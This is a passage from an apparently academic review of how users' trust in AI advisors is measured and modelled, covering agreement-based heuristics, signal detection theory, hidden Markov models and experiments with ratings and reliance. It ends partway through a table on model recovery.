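The agreement rule works to some extent because two people who are usually right usually agree. If the user is right 70 per cent of the time, an independent advisor who is right 80 per cent of the time agrees with them in 62 per cent of cases, and one who is right 60 per cent of the time agrees in 54 per cent. A user following the rule would rank the two correctly but underestimate the better one. Even a perfect advisor would agree only 70 per cent of the time, so the user could never discover from agreement alone that an advisor was more accurate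 than they were.

Users can better estimate an advisor's accuracy from agreement if they take their own confidence into account. Suppose a user is certain and right about half the questions and guesses on the rest, for an overall accuracy of 75 per cent. An advisor who is right 80 per cent of the time agrees with 80 per cent of the certain answers and half of the guesses. Counting agreement over all the questions gives 65 per cent. A user who counts only the certain answers gets 80 per cent, and so learns that the advisor is more accurate than they are.

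In the first experiment, each advisor was right either 60 or 80 per cent of the time, and one group of 23 people received feedback while another group of 23 did not. Even without feedback, participants moved further towards the advice of the more accurate advisors. The researchers found no reliable difference between the groups, but with so few people they could easily have missed a moderate one.

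The second experiment separated accuracy from agreement. Each advisor was right about 60 or 80 per cent of the time and, independently of that, agreed with the participant about 60 or 80 per cent of the time. With feedback, the trust ratings of another 23 people depended mainly on accuracy, although agreement still raised them. Without feedback, ratings depended on agreement and showed no effect of accuracy. In that group, accuracy still had a small effect on influence, which the agreement rule alone can't easily explain.

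One of these advisors was right 60 per cent of the time but agreed with the participant 80 per cent of the time. She was programmed to agree with 79 per cent of a participant's correct answers and 83 per cent of their wrong ones, so her agreement was slight evidence that the participant had made a mistake. An ideal listener would have become less confident on hearing it.

In the third experiment, three advisors had the same accuracy and the same overall agreement rate. They differed in when they agreed with a correct first answer:

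| Advisor | Agreed when the participant was unsure | Agreed when the participant was confident |
|---|---|---|
| Shares the participant's leanings | 60% | 80% |
| Neutral | 70% | 70% |
| Opposite leanings | 80% | 60% |

Participants without feedback gave the first advisor the highest trust ratings, while those with feedback gave her the lowest. The accuracy and agreement rules both predict no difference between the three advisors, so this result favours the rule that uses confidence. That rule doesn't fit perfectly, though. It predicts the least trust in the advisor with opposite leanings, but participants without feedback rated her slightly above the neutral advisor and not significantly below the first.

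### Agreement with a machine

Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, found a similar effect with advice from a machine-learning model. Participants predicted whether people at a speed-dating event would want to meet their date again. For each case, they made a first prediction, saw the model's and then made a final one. An earlier group had felt confident about the first 20 cases and mostly given the same answers. The researchers used the last ten, which people had felt unsure about, to measure reliance.

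In the first experiment, 301 people received no feedback. The researchers set the model to match the majority's prediction on 40, 70 or 100 per cent of the first 20 cases, while keeping its accuracy at 70 per cent throughout. On the last ten cases, the model made the same predictions for everyone. People in the 100 per cent group had significantly higher agreement and switch rates than people in the 40 per cent group, and believed the model was more accurate. The difference in reliance was moderate, about half a standard deviation for the switch rate, and appeared whether the model was right or wrong.

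The design shows how this habit can lead people to rely more on the less useful AI. Most people were right on 14 of the first 20 cases and confidently wrong on the other six. The model that always agreed with the majority repeated all six errors. The model that agreed 40 per cent of the time made six different errors, but it was right on all six cases that most people got wrong. Both models were right 14 times out of 20, but only the second could have corrected a typical user's mistakes, and people relied on it less.

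Users who judge an AI by how often it agrees with them can trust a more accurate AI less than one that shares their errors. If a user is right 70 per cent of the time, an AI with exactly the same errors would agree with them in every case, while an AI that was right 80 per cent of the time, with errors independent of the user's, would agree in 62 per cent. Weighting agreement by the user's confidence doesn't help if the user is confident about the errors they share with the AI. Users need outside information to notice these errors.

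A single accuracy figure may be enough to outweigh the effect of earlier agreement. In a second experiment with 466 people, Lu and Yin told participants after the first 20 cases that the model had been right on either 50 or 80 per cent of them. Those who saw the higher figure relied on the model more, and earlier agreement no longer had a significant overall effect. Among those told 80 per cent, people who had often disagreed with the model relied on it slightly more than people who had usually agreed, but the difference was not significant. Lu and Yin suggest that people who had often disagreed may have doubted their own judgement after learning that the model was usually right.

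Their third experiment varied how confident people were likely to be when they agreed or disagreed with the model. Disagreement on cases where people felt confident reduced later reliance if they had also felt confident when they agreed with the model, but made no significant difference if they had mostly been unsure when they agreed. The confidence rule predicts lower trust in both situations, so people may be doing something more complicated than keeping a weighted tally.

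These results mean that trust can change even without accuracy feedback, each time the user compares the advice with their own opinion. In a hidden-state model, that comparison could be an input to the transition model, but the system would need the user's first answer and preferably their confidence. The final decision alone doesn't show whether the AI's answer reassured the user or had to persuade them.

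### When only the system knows the answers

Herse and colleagues consider a setting where users never learn the outcomes but the system knows the correct answers to some of the cases. They measure the user's tendency to accept advice with signal detection theory, a method from psychology for analysing how people pick out a signal from noise. The "signal" here is a correct recommendation. Let H be the share of correct recommendations that the user accepts and F the share of wrong ones. With z as the function that converts a share into a distance from the centre of a normal distribution, the two main quantities are

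d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

Sensitivity, d′, measures how well the user tells right advice from wrong. Response bias, c, measures the user's tendency to accept or reject advice, and is negative when the user leans towards accepting. Herse and colleagues treat c as an observation of trust, which is better than using the agreement rate because it separates the tendency to accept advice from the ability to judge it.

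It can distinguish the first two users in the earlier example, who both agreed with the AI in 74 per cent of cases. The user who often defers has a c of −0.44, and the skilled user who never defers has a c of 0. But the third user, who never defers but shares some of the AI's errors, has a c of −0.42 and so would appear to trust the AI almost as much as the first.

The human data came from an online experiment in which 118 people without medical training looked for viral pneumonia in X-rays. They judged 20 images three times each. On every trial they gave a first answer, saw a recommendation from a pictured robot and gave a final answer. The robot was right 60 per cent of the time, but participants never learned whether they or the robot had been correct. Before each recommendation, the robot displayed a neutral announcement, a disclaimer that the image might affect its judgement, or a request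 for more information, which had no effect on the recommendation. People changed their answer to follow the robot 26 per cent of the time after the neutral announcement, 23 per cent after the disclaimer and 22 per cent after the request.

The researchers then simulated these participants from their measured values of d′ and c. A POMDP with three levels of trust chose which message to show and kept it for 20 cases at a time. The system had the correct answers to ten of those cases and used them to measure c and check whether the user's accuracy had improved. It then updated its trust estimate and chose the next message. After 100 rounds, average accuracy on the other cases was 63 per cent with the POMDP, 58 per cent with the neutral announcement every time, and 55 per cent with messages chosen at random.

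This is a modest gain over a weak baseline, since a user who accepted every recommendation would be right 60 per cent of the time. It also doesn't show that the system was tracking changes in trust. Each simulated user's behaviour depended on the current message and the difficulty of the image, not on earlier cases. Much of the gain could therefore have come from finding the best message for each user, and a program that tried all three and kept the most successful might have done as well. Using the method with real people would also require a steady stream of cases with known answers.

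### Assistants that are consistently wrong

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, a set of four experiments, gives the clearest evidence of how much feedback matters. Participants first answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and facts, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an assistant. The researchers told the assistant which answer to argue for, so that it was right on all, half or none of the first four questions. On the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant's initial answer, so the share of participants it persuaded is a switch rate.

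The first two experiments used GPT-4.5 and differed mainly in whether participants learned the correct answer after each conversation. The third assigned people to feedback or no feedback at random, and compared conversations with a bare hint that only stated an answer. The table shows how often the assistant won people over on the fifth question:

| Fifth question | Feedback: had been right | Feedback: had been wrong | No feedback: had been right | No feedback: had been wrong |
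|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant unsure, conversation (experiments 1 and 2) | 95% | 61% | 90% | 89% |
| Participant confident and correct, conversation (experiment 3) | 67% | 21% | 38% | 48% |
| Participant confident and correct, hint only (experiment 3) | 25% | 6% | 19% | 16% |

An assistant that had been wrong four times lost much of its influence when participants received feedback, but its record made no significant difference when they didn't. The top row needs care because the researchers estimate that people this unsure would have switched about 40 per cent of the time by chance. In the third experiment, where participants started out about 95 per cent confident, the chance rate was only about 3 per cent.

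The study design explains much of the apparent conflict between these results and Pescetelli and Yeung's finding that people can recognise better advisors without feedback. On the first four questions, each participant had been confidently right twice and confidently wrong twice. An assistant that was always right agreed with the two correct answers, and one that was always wrong agreed with the two incorrect ones, so both agreed half the time. Participants therefore couldn't have told the assistants apart by how often they agreed, even by giving more weight to agreement with confident answers.

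Participants could sometimes detect bad advice as it was given. Among people without feedback in the third experiment, the assistant won 81 per cent of the early disagreements when it argued for the correct answer and 48 per cent when it argued for the wrong one. With bare hints, the figures were 25 and 32 per cent, so the advantage for correct answers seems to have come from the arguments. But resisting some bad arguments didn't make people more sceptical on the fifth question. A model that inferred trust from the early decisions would therefore have estimated lower trust among people with the unreliable assistant and wrongly predicted that they would rely on it less later.

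The experiments also suggest that trust in these assistants starts high and falls when feedback exposes errors, rather than growing slowly with each success. In the first experiment, when people disagreed with an assistant that was right half the time, they deferred to it in 77 per cent of cases on the first question but 54 per cent on the fourth. In the second experiment, there was no such decline without feedback.

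The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisors and gave everyone feedback. On the fifth question, GPT-5 persuaded 90 per cent of people if it had been right on all four earlier questions and 55 per cent if it had been right on two. For human advisors the figures were 51 and 45 per cent, not a significant difference. Results from experiments with human advisors may therefore be a poor guide to how quickly people respond to an AI's record. Differences in the advisors' explanations could account for some of the gap, because when defending the correct answer, human advisors made false statements in 35 per cent of conversations, compared with 5 per cent for GPT-5.

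## Whether a hidden trust state predicts reliance better

A model can predict acceptance well without identifying its cause, so a hidden trust state might still be the best way to forecast what a user will do next, even though acceptance is an ambiguous sign of trust. Li and colleagues fitted their hidden Markov model and five other models to the same decisions, and theirs predicted individual decisions best. The reason is less clear, because the other models differ from it in several ways besides lacking a hidden state.

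### The income-guessing experiment

Li and colleagues recruited workers in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. Each participant first guessed five people's incomes without advice and saw the right answer each time. They then made 20 guesses with recommendations from a boosted-trees classifier, again with immediate feedback. The cases came from a pool of 500, and the researchers made sure exactly 15 of the 20 recommendations each participant received were right.

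Participants started with 200 points and earned 10 for each correct answer. For each wrong answer, they lost 5 points in the low-penalty group and 20 in the high-penalty group. Forty points were worth 10 cents, so the 20-point penalty was worth 5 cents. Someone who accepted every recommendation would have finished with 325 points under the low penalty and 250 under the high one. After the researchers removed people who failed an attention check, 127 participants remained in the low-penalty group and 118 in the high-penalty group.

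To test the models, the researchers divided the 245 participants into five groups of 49. They trained each model on four groups, predicted the decisions of the fifth, and repeated this until they had predicted every group. The models were therefore always tested on people they had not been trained on, although they could use a participant's earlier decisions to predict later ones, as a working system would.

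The models make very different use of those earlier decisions:

| Model | What it carries forward from earlier rounds |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression, boosted trees | Whether the last recommendation was right and whether the user accepted it |
| LSTM | Potentially the whole sequence of decisions and outcomes |
| Cost-benefit model | The AI's record, but not the user's decisions |
| Hu and colleagues' rule | A running trust value, which each round's feedback changes |
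| Hidden Markov model | The most likely trust level, given all decisions and feedback so far |

### The three comparisons

Li and colleagues first compared how well the models reproduced the share of participants who accepted the advice in each of the 20 rounds. The hidden Markov model and Hu and colleagues' rule matched these shares more closely than the other models did, under both penalties. This is a fairly easy test, because a model can get the overall share right even if it is wrong about which participants accepted the advice.

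The researchers next compared responses to feedback, grouping decisions by which of the four kinds of feedback the participant had received in the previous round. For each group, they drew 100,000 random resamples of the decisions to see how much the acceptance rate might vary by chance, and did the same with each model's predictions. The hidden Markov model's distribution of acceptance rates was closest to the real one in all four groups. But the resampling treats decisions as independent, and decisions by the same person usually aren't, so the real acceptance rates are less certain than these distributions suggest.

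The hidden Markov model predicted individual decisions better than all five alternatives. Hu and colleagues' rule did significantly worse on these decisions, even though it had sometimes matched the hidden Markov model on the population curve. That difference matters for adapting an AI's advice to a particular user, since a model that gets only the average right can't be used to predict which users are about to reject good advice.

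The article plots the individual scores without printing them and puts the exact figures for the other two comparisons in a supplement, so its text gives a ranking but not the size of the lead. The error bars are based on the scores from the five test groups. Any two of the training sets share three of their four groups, so these scores are not independent and the error bars probably understate the uncertainty.

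### How the scoring affects the ranking

The score for individual decisions is macro-F1, the average of the model's F1 scores for rejection and acceptance. Rejections therefore count for as much as acceptances, even if they are much rarer. The F1 score for rejection is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), where precision is the share of predicted rejections that were correct and recall is the share of real rejections that the model predicted. The F1 score for acceptance is calculated in the same way.

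Suppose users accept 80 per cent of recommendations. A model that always predicts acceptance is right 80 per cent of the time, but its F1 score is 0.89 for acceptance and 0 for rejection, so its macro-F1, the average of the two, is 0.44. A rule that predicts acceptance at random 80 per cent of the time is right 68 per cent of the time, but its F1 scores are 0.8 and 0.2, so its macro-F1 is 0.5. Li and colleagues use such a random rule as their reference line. Its expected macro-F1 is about 0.5 whatever the acceptance rate, because its two F1 scores equal the shares of acceptances and rejections, which add up to one.

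Macro-F1 therefore favours models that sometimes predict rejection. The cost-benefit model rarely does so if its forecasts are converted into the more likely decision, as the hidden Markov model's are. It predicts acceptance whenever it estimates perceived accuracy at above one half, which will be true in most rounds when the AI is right three times in four. Even if every user accepted with a probability of, say, 0.8 and the model forecast exactly that, it would score 0.44, which is worse than random guessing.

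The experiment also gives the cost-benefit model little variation to base its predictions on. Before the last round, every participant has seen the AI get either 14 or 15 of 19 cases right. If older cases count as much as recent ones, the model's estimate of perceived accuracy is either 74 or 79 per cent. The model can't explain why two people in the same penalty group behave differently, except through the order in which the errors came. A study that gave different users AIs of different accuracy would be a fairer test of a model based on the AI's record.

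A better score for this purpose would use the probability that each model gave to the decision the user made. If the user rejected the advice, a model that had given acceptance a probability of 0.6 would score better than one that had given it 0.9, whereas macro-F1 treats both as the same wrong prediction. This score would also avoid penalising the hidden Markov model for discarding every trust level except the most likely one.

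### Removing feedback and context

Li and colleagues removed parts of the model one at a time to see which ones mattered for predicting individual decisions. Removing the last round's feedback from either the trust dynamics or the decision part made the predictions significantly worse. Removing the task context had a smaller effect, and removing it from the decision part made no significant difference. They conclude that feedback probably affects reliance both directly and through trust, while context affects it mainly through trust.

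The conclusion about feedback needs qualifying because feedback in this model includes the user's last decision as well as whether the AI was correct. Without feedback, predictions could get worse because the model lacks information about the AI's latest mistake, or because it lacks direct information about what the user just did. People who tend to repeat their last choice would produce the second effect even if they ignored the AI's accuracy. Removing only the AI's correctness from the feedback would separate the two effects.

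The weak direct effect of context may also result from the model's setup. The context, as described, doesn't include the AI's answer. A participant who sees that someone has a doctorate may be more likely to accept "over $50,000" and less likely to accept "under $50,000". Without the AI's answer, the regression has to give education a single effect on acceptance, so the two tendencies partly cancel. The case may therefore influence decisions directly in a way this model can't represent.

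### What the fitted transitions show

Li and colleagues then fitted the model to all 245 participants to examine how trust moved between levels. The probability of staying at the same level was higher under the high penalty than under the low one, by 1.6 percentage points for low trust, 4.3 for medium and 2.6 for high. These differences are modest. For example, if users at medium trust had an 80 per cent chance of staying there from one round to the next under the low penalty, a rise of 4.3 points would lengthen their average spell at that level from 5 rounds to 6.4.

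The researchers conclude that trust is more stable when more is at stake. The cost-benefit model could explain the same pattern without trust, because it predicts that users choose the better option more consistently when the penalty is higher. In a hidden Markov model, more consistent choices would appear as more persistent trust levels. The comparison is also between two different groups of people, and the researchers report no margins of error for the differences.

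The effects of feedback are larger. The table shows how much the probability of moving to each level changes, in percentage points, when the last recommendation was right and not wrong:

| Trust before | User's response to the advice | To low | To medium | To high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Accepted | +19.3 | −23.4 | +4.1 |
| Medium | Accepted | −11.5 | +12.4 | −0.9 |
| High | Accepted | −7.4 | −7.5 | +14.9 |
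| Low | Rejected | −12.3 | +9.9 | +2.4 |
| Medium | Rejected | −9.0 | +17.6 | −8.6 |
| High | Rejected | −0.5 | −0.4 | +0.9 |

Correct advice makes every downward move in trust less likely, whether or not the user accepted it. But the effect is less than one point for high-trust users who rejected it.

Upward moves are less consistent. When Li and colleagues add up the changes for the three upward moves (low to medium, low to high and medium to high), the total is −20.2 points for users who had accepted the advice and +3.7 for those who had rejected it. They infer that correct advice slightly raises the chance of gaining trust only if the user had rejected it.

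This result is fragile. The +3.7 combines a gain of 12.3 points for low-trust users with a loss of 8.6 for medium-trust users, and it weights both groups equally regardless of how many decisions each contributed. Only about 1,160 of the 4,655 decisions that followed feedback came after an AI error. These are split among six combinations of trust level and response, which leaves fewer than 200 decisions per combination on average, and some must have far fewer.

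Counting only upward moves also understates how much correct advice helps. If we count a move between low and high as two levels, we can calculate how much higher trust ends up on average after correct advice than after wrong advice. Among users who had accepted the advice, the difference is +0.22 of a level at high trust, +0.11 at medium and −0.15 at low. Among users who had rejected it, the difference is +0.15 at low trust and close to zero at the other two levels.

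Correct advice thus helps trusting users who accepted it keep their trust, and helps distrustful users who rejected it gain trust. Data on these two combinations are also relatively plentiful, because high-trust users accept most often and low-trust users reject most often.

The gain among distrustful users who had rejected good advice may instead come from a loss of self-confidence. A participant who rejects correct advice learns that the AI was right and their own answer was wrong. They may follow the next recommendation because they trust themselves less, while their opinion of the AI stays the same. *A Computational Model of Coupled Human Trust and Self-confidence Dynamics* (Williams, Yuh and Jain, 2023) uses data from 340 participants to model trust and self-confidence as separate variables, each either high or low. A model with trust as its only hidden variable will count a loss of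 self-confidence as a gain in trust.

### What else the hidden levels could be

Participants in Li and colleagues' study did not give an answer before seeing the AI's advice, so the hidden trust levels could partly reflect how good people are at guessing incomes. More skilled people tend to agree with the AI more often even if they ignore it. The five practice guesses could have provided a rough measure of that skill, but the model's listed inputs do not include them.

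Stable differences between people could also have contributed to the hidden Markov model's better score, even if nobody's trust ever changed. Suppose that half of all users accept 90 per cent of recommendations and the other half accept 40 per cent, whatever the AI does. One user has accepted all of the last ten recommendations, and another has accepted four of the ten, including the latest. A model that uses only the last decision gives both users a 0.75 chance of accepting the next recommendation. A hidden Markov model with two permanent levels gives the first user a 0.90 chance and the second a 0.40 chance, both correct. It therefore predicts that the second user will reject the next recommendation, and correctly predicted rejections raise macro-F1.

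The logistic regression and the boosted trees may therefore be at a disadvantage partly because of their shorter memory. In *Mix and Match*, Lu, Amin Mahmoo and colleagues (2024) started from differences between people. Their framework identifies several types of decision-maker who adopt AI recommendations in different ways.

The LSTM is a better control because it can use the whole history, but it had only 3,920 decisions to learn from in each round of testing. The hidden Markov model has much less to learn because it assumes that a user's history can be reduced to one of three levels. It beat the LSTM, which shows that this assumption is useful when data are scarce. With data from thousands of users, the ranking might well change.

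The hidden Markov model's lead over Hu and colleagues' rule is the most interesting, since both models have a trust variable and respond to every round of feedback. But they differ in at least three ways. The hidden Markov model uses separate levels of trust instead of a continuous value, lets the current case affect how trust changes, and uses the person's decisions to correct its estimate of trust. Hu and colleagues' rule has no such correction, so if it overestimates a user's trust and the user then rejects the advice, the rejection can affect the estimate only as part of the feedback. Correction may be the main reason the hidden Markov model predicts individuals better, because it can correct a poor initial guess about someone.

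These results come from one task, which required no special knowledge and had only two possible answers. Li and colleagues say that their model still needs testing on tasks where expertise matters, and would need adjusting for an AI that shows its confidence or explains its answers, which their classifier did not do. Many current AI systems give reasons for their recommendations, so users can judge those reasons as well as the system's record.

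### A comparison that would isolate the hidden state

Testing on new participants already protects against one kind of excess flexibility. If a model's extra parameters merely fitted chance patterns in the training data, they would make its predictions for other people worse. However, this doesn't penalise flexibility that captures something real, such as skill or habit, under the name of trust. To see whether changing trust is responsible for better predictions, researchers would need rivals that have the same information but lack one particular feature of the hidden state:

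| Rival to the full hidden Markov model | What it would mean if the full model predicted better |
|---|---|
| A regression that includes the user's acceptance rate so far and the AI's record | The hidden levels hold more than a simple summary of the history |
| The same levels, but each user stays at one permanently | Users change over time as well as differing from each other |
| The same levels, with changes that don't depend on whether the AI was right | Accuracy feedback helps to explain those changes |

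The most informative comparison would be with a model in which each person's trust level is permanent. This model is easy to build by setting every probability of changing level to zero, and feedback could still affect the next decision directly. If it predicted as well as the full model, the hidden levels would describe types of people, and there would be no need to say that their trust had changed.

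Li and colleagues' version without feedback in the trust dynamics comes close to the last row of the table. But it also removes the user's last decision from those dynamics, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the AI's accuracy.

All the models should also receive an estimate of what the user would have answered alone, either from a recorded first answer or from a method like Tejeda and colleagues'. Otherwise, the model with the most flexible hidden state can gain an advantage by learning each user's skill. Making the AI suddenly better or worse for a random half of the participants would also help, because a model with permanent types would then have to account for a change in reliance in only one half.

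### Newer evidence on trust and expectations

*Trust in AI is dynamically updated based on users' expectations* (Cooper et al., 2025) provides some independent support for a trust variable. It reports an experiment in which a large online sample tried to spot deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or recordings made with AI, and received AI advice on which items were fake. Some people saw the advice while deciding and others saw it after an initial evaluation. The advice improved detection, and its timing made no difference to performance. Computational modelling indicated that participants' willingness to agree with the AI depended on a changing level of trust, which depended on how capable they expected the AI to be.

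This fits a running estimate at least as well as a set of hidden levels. If trust responds to the gap between what the user expected and what happened, an AI error should matter more to someone who expected it to be right 90 per cent of the time than to someone who expected 60 per cent. A hidden Markov model can represent this roughly, by giving each trust level a different probability of dropping to a lower one after an error. Cooper and colleagues' result supports the idea that trust helps to explain reliance, but it doesn't show which kind of trust variable predicts reliance best. The timing of the advice didn't affect performance, which suggests that researchers could collect first answers in similar tasks with little effect on performance.

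Ratings from the experiment with grammar, travel and image questions are consistent with this. Biswas and colleagues found that participants were more likely to change their rating of the AI when its performance was further from what they had expected. For someone who expected the AI to be right 80 per cent of the time, the fitted odds of changing the rating were about 2.2 times as high after an error as after a correct answer. When participants changed their rating, the average change was about 19 points more positive, on a 100-point scale, after a correct answer than after an error.

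Participants changed 30 per cent of their ratings after letting the AI answer and 33 per cent after answering themselves, so relying on the AI made little difference to how often ratings changed. This gives no sign that people generally learn much more from the AI's performance when they have relied on it. It doesn't contradict Li and colleagues' transitions, though, because those also concern the direction of change.

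Li and Steyvers report that their running estimate matched 75 per cent of participants' judgements of whether the AI was right. Its average log-likelihood per trial was −0.38, so it gave a typical judgement a probability of about 0.68, compared with 0.5 for a coin toss. However, they estimated six parameters for each person from the same 50 judgements they used to measure the fit, and they compared the model only with chance. The result shows that a running estimate can account for much of what people do without any hidden levels. These scores can't be compared directly with Li and colleagues' scores, which come from a different task and from people whose data were not used in training.

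Biswas and colleagues fitted 18 rules to people's ratings of the AI, not to their reliance on it. They used 656 short series of ratings, each from one person on one task. The rule that ratings never change fitted best most often, in 36 per cent of the series. A rule with different responses to good and bad news came second. But when they simulated users with known rules, they identified this second rule correctly only 40 per cent of the time.

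Li and colleagues had 20 decisions per person instead of ten ratings, and fitted one model to everyone, which makes the task easier. But a decision to accept or reject carries less information than a rating from 0 to 100, so the same kind of simulation would be a useful check on their result. Researchers could simulate 245 people whose trust changes, 245 who have permanent habits and 245 who follow the cost-benefit model, then run the full comparison on each group. If the hidden Markov model also won when nobody's trust had changed, its win on the real data would be poor evidence that the participants' trust had changed.

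## Whether the inferred state is trust

A hidden-state model could predict reliance better than every model it is compared with, even if its hidden state measures the user's skill, caution or self-confidence instead of trust. A more direct check is to ask users how much they trust the AI and compare their answers with an estimate made without those answers.

### Comparing estimates with reported trust

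Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) ran such a check in *Adjust for Trust*. Each participant worked through 30 problems. On each problem, they answered alone, saw the AI's answer and its stated confidence, gave a final answer and learned the correct one. They then rated from 0 to 10 how much they trusted the AI to help them with the task. Some participants were laypeople answering science questions with two options, and others were doctors choosing between four diagnoses.

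When a participant's first answer differed from the AI's, the switch rate rose with the participant's latest trust rating. The correlations were 0.80 to 0.95 in three experiments, but they compare the averages of at most 11 groups of cases, sorted by rating, so they don't show how well a rating predicts a single decision. Better evidence on that comes from the doctors, who rejected 68 per cent of correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40 per cent otherwise. Starting from even odds, seeing a doctor reject a correct diagnosis raises the probability of low trust only to 0.68 / (0.68 + 0.40) = 0.63.

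In the armour model, a single rejection was enough to infer low trust with near certainty. But that model's trust levels came from the decisions themselves. When trust is measured by a separate question, one decision is much weaker evidence of it.

Srinivasan and Thomason then tried to estimate the ratings from the history of the interaction. Two of their five estimators keep a running score τ, which starts at 0 and changes after each case:

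τₜ = r(2aₜ − 1) + (1 − r)τₜ₋₁

Here aₜ is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, and r sets how much the latest outcome counts. With r = 0.2, two correct answers raise the score to 0.36, and an error then lowers it to 0.09. The second version multiplies each outcome by the AI's stated confidence, so a confident error lowers the score more.

The researchers used 45 sessions to choose the smoothing weights and train a regression, then tested all five estimators on 30 other sessions, which contained 900 cases:

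| Estimator | Correlation with reported trust | F1 for high trust | F1 for low trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's accuracy over the last five cases | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| AI's accuracy minus the user's own, so far | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| Running score | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Running score weighted by AI's confidence | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| Regression that predicts each change in trust | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.50 |

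A correlation of 1 would mean that the estimates and the ratings rise and fall together in perfect proportion, and 0 would mean that they have no linear relationship. The squared correlation is the share of the variation in ratings that a straight-line prediction from the estimate would explain, which is 26 per cent for the best estimator and 6 per cent for the worst.

The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, here measures how well an estimator picks out moments of low or high trust. An F1 of 0.5 could mean that half the alarms were false and half the real moments were missed. That may be little better than using no estimator. If a quarter of all moments were low in trust, flagging every moment would give a precision of 0.25, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.4.

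These estimators were simpler than a fitted hidden Markov model or POMDP. Four of the five ignore whether the user took the AI's advice, which is the main evidence that a hidden-state model uses. The running scores also start everyone at the same level and treat everyone alike afterwards, so they can't represent a user who distrusted the AI from the beginning. Guo and Yang's Beta model followed reported trust much more closely, but it used some of each user's own ratings. The weak results therefore show that an AI's record is a poor guide to a particular user's trust. They don't show how well a model that also learned from the user's decisions would do.

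The same kind of data would allow a stronger test. Researchers could fit a hidden Markov model to the decisions and feedback alone, then compare the inferred levels with the trust ratings. If the hidden state is trust, the inferred levels should match the ratings better than the AI's record does, even among users of similar skill.

A model could still fail this test for a good reason. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* points out that how far people move towards advice reflects their trust in the advisor relative to their trust in themselves. An expert and a novice might both rate an AI 7 out of 10, but the expert would probably follow it less. A model given only their decisions would then assign the expert lower trust.

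### What a rating measures

The ratings also contain noise, which limits how well any estimate can match them. If 70 per cent of the variation in ratings came from real differences in trust and the rest was noise, even a perfect estimate of trust would correlate with the ratings at only 0.84.

Researchers also use different questions to measure trust. Srinivasan and Thomason ask about trust, but describe the answers both as a belief in the AI's helpfulness and as a perception of its reliability. Biswas and colleagues used separate ratings in their experiment with grammar, travel and image questions. Participants rated the AI's chance of being right next time from 0 to 100, and rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that they trusted the system and that they could rely on it. Most of the analysis uses the 0-to-100 rating, which measures perceived accuracy.

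To judge whether people changed this rating enough, the researchers needed to know how firmly each person held their initial belief. Before each task, participants said what they would believe if the AI's next answer were right, and what they would believe if it were wrong. Suppose someone starts at 60 per cent and expects to move to 64 after a right answer or 54 after a wrong one. This is how a person would behave if their initial belief were worth nine earlier outcomes. If n₀ is this number, m is the Bayesian estimate before trial t, and f is 1 or 0 for a right or wrong answer, Bayes' rule calls for a change of

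(f − m) / (n₀ + t)

For this person, the first right answer should raise the estimate by 0.4 / 10, or 4 percentage points, as they predicted. By the tenth trial, if the estimate is still about 60 per cent, a right answer should raise it by only about 2 points.

On average, participants' ratings moved in the right direction but about half as far as this benchmark. A slope of 1 would mean that ratings changed by the Bayesian amount. The slope was 0.52 under the strictest rules for accepting answers to the hypothetical questions, and 0.47 to 0.49 under looser ones. Some of these answers made no sense, for example because the person didn't expect a success to raise their rating. Of the 720 series of ten ratings, 440 had usable answers. For another 216, the researchers assumed an initial belief worth ten outcomes, and they could not calculate a benchmark for the remaining 64.

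A slope of about one half seems to describe cautious learners who give every outcome half its proper weight. The later reanalysis by Biswas and colleagues shows that hardly anyone's ratings looked like that. Besides the 67 per cent of ratings that did not change at all, another 9 per cent changed by less than five points. The slope depends heavily on which ratings go into it:

| Ratings included | Slope |
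|---|---|
| All series with a benchmark | 0.494 |
| Without series best described as never changing | 0.682 |
| Only series with at least two changes | 0.719 |
| Only the ratings that changed | 0.949 |

The researchers treat the 0.949 in the last row as a description of the ratings that changed, not as a learning rate. Whether a rating changes depends partly on how surprising the feedback was, so these ratings are not a fair sample of how people respond. The figure therefore does not show that people learn almost perfectly whenever they pay attention.

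The selected slope could be very misleading. Suppose Bayes' rule calls for a change of 10 points, everyone's belief moves by only 5, and everyone rounds their rating to the nearest 10. About half the time, the 5-point move will be too small to change the rounded rating, and the other half, the rating will jump by 10. The slope is then 0.5 over all ratings but 1 among those that changed, even though everyone learned at half the Bayesian rate.

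Suppose instead that people ignore half of all outcomes and respond to the others exactly as Bayes' rule requires. The two slopes are again 0.5 and 1, so we can't use the slopes to distinguish the two groups, even though their hidden states differ. The first group's beliefs change steadily but are reported coarsely, while the second group's beliefs often don't change.

Rounding could explain many of the unchanged ratings. Standard Bayesian updating, applied to the participants' series, would leave 4.9 per cent of ratings unchanged. A version that rounds the ratings, and can give the evidence more or less than its full weight, would leave 67.2 per cent unchanged, compared with 66.7 per cent in the data. However, the researchers chose the coarseness of the rounding and the weight of the evidence separately for each series, which gave the model a lot of freedom to match the runs of unchanged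 ratings.

Other results look more like real stubbornness, or at least a stable personal habit. Participants who never changed a rating in 30 trials missed the AI's true accuracy by an average of 29.5 points at the end of a task, compared with 21.1 for the others, although both groups had started about equally far off. The habit also carried over between tasks. When "never changes" best described a person's ratings on both of their other tasks, it also best described their ratings on the current one 82 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent when it best described neither. Some people may be slow to revise their beliefs, and some may just leave the slider where it is.

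Training a model to reproduce ratings is a problem because the model could predict them well partly by learning how each person uses the scale. The ratings are still informative, since they predicted whether people let the AI answer. But as with decisions, the model needs an observation model for ratings, and it should allow a person's view of the AI's accuracy to change while their rating stays the same.

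### What a short series can identify

More careful modelling might reveal whether a particular person is stubborn, rounds their answers or discounts old evidence. Biswas and colleagues tested whether ten ratings are enough to do this, using a method called model recovery. They simulated 25 series of ten ratings from each of several rules, fitted the candidate models to every series, and counted how often the best-fitting model was the one that had produced the data. They used the Bayesian information criterion to choose the winner:

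| Rule that produced the ratings | Correctly identified |
|---|---|
| Ratings never change | 60% |
| Ratings change only when the Bayesian change is large enough | 48% |
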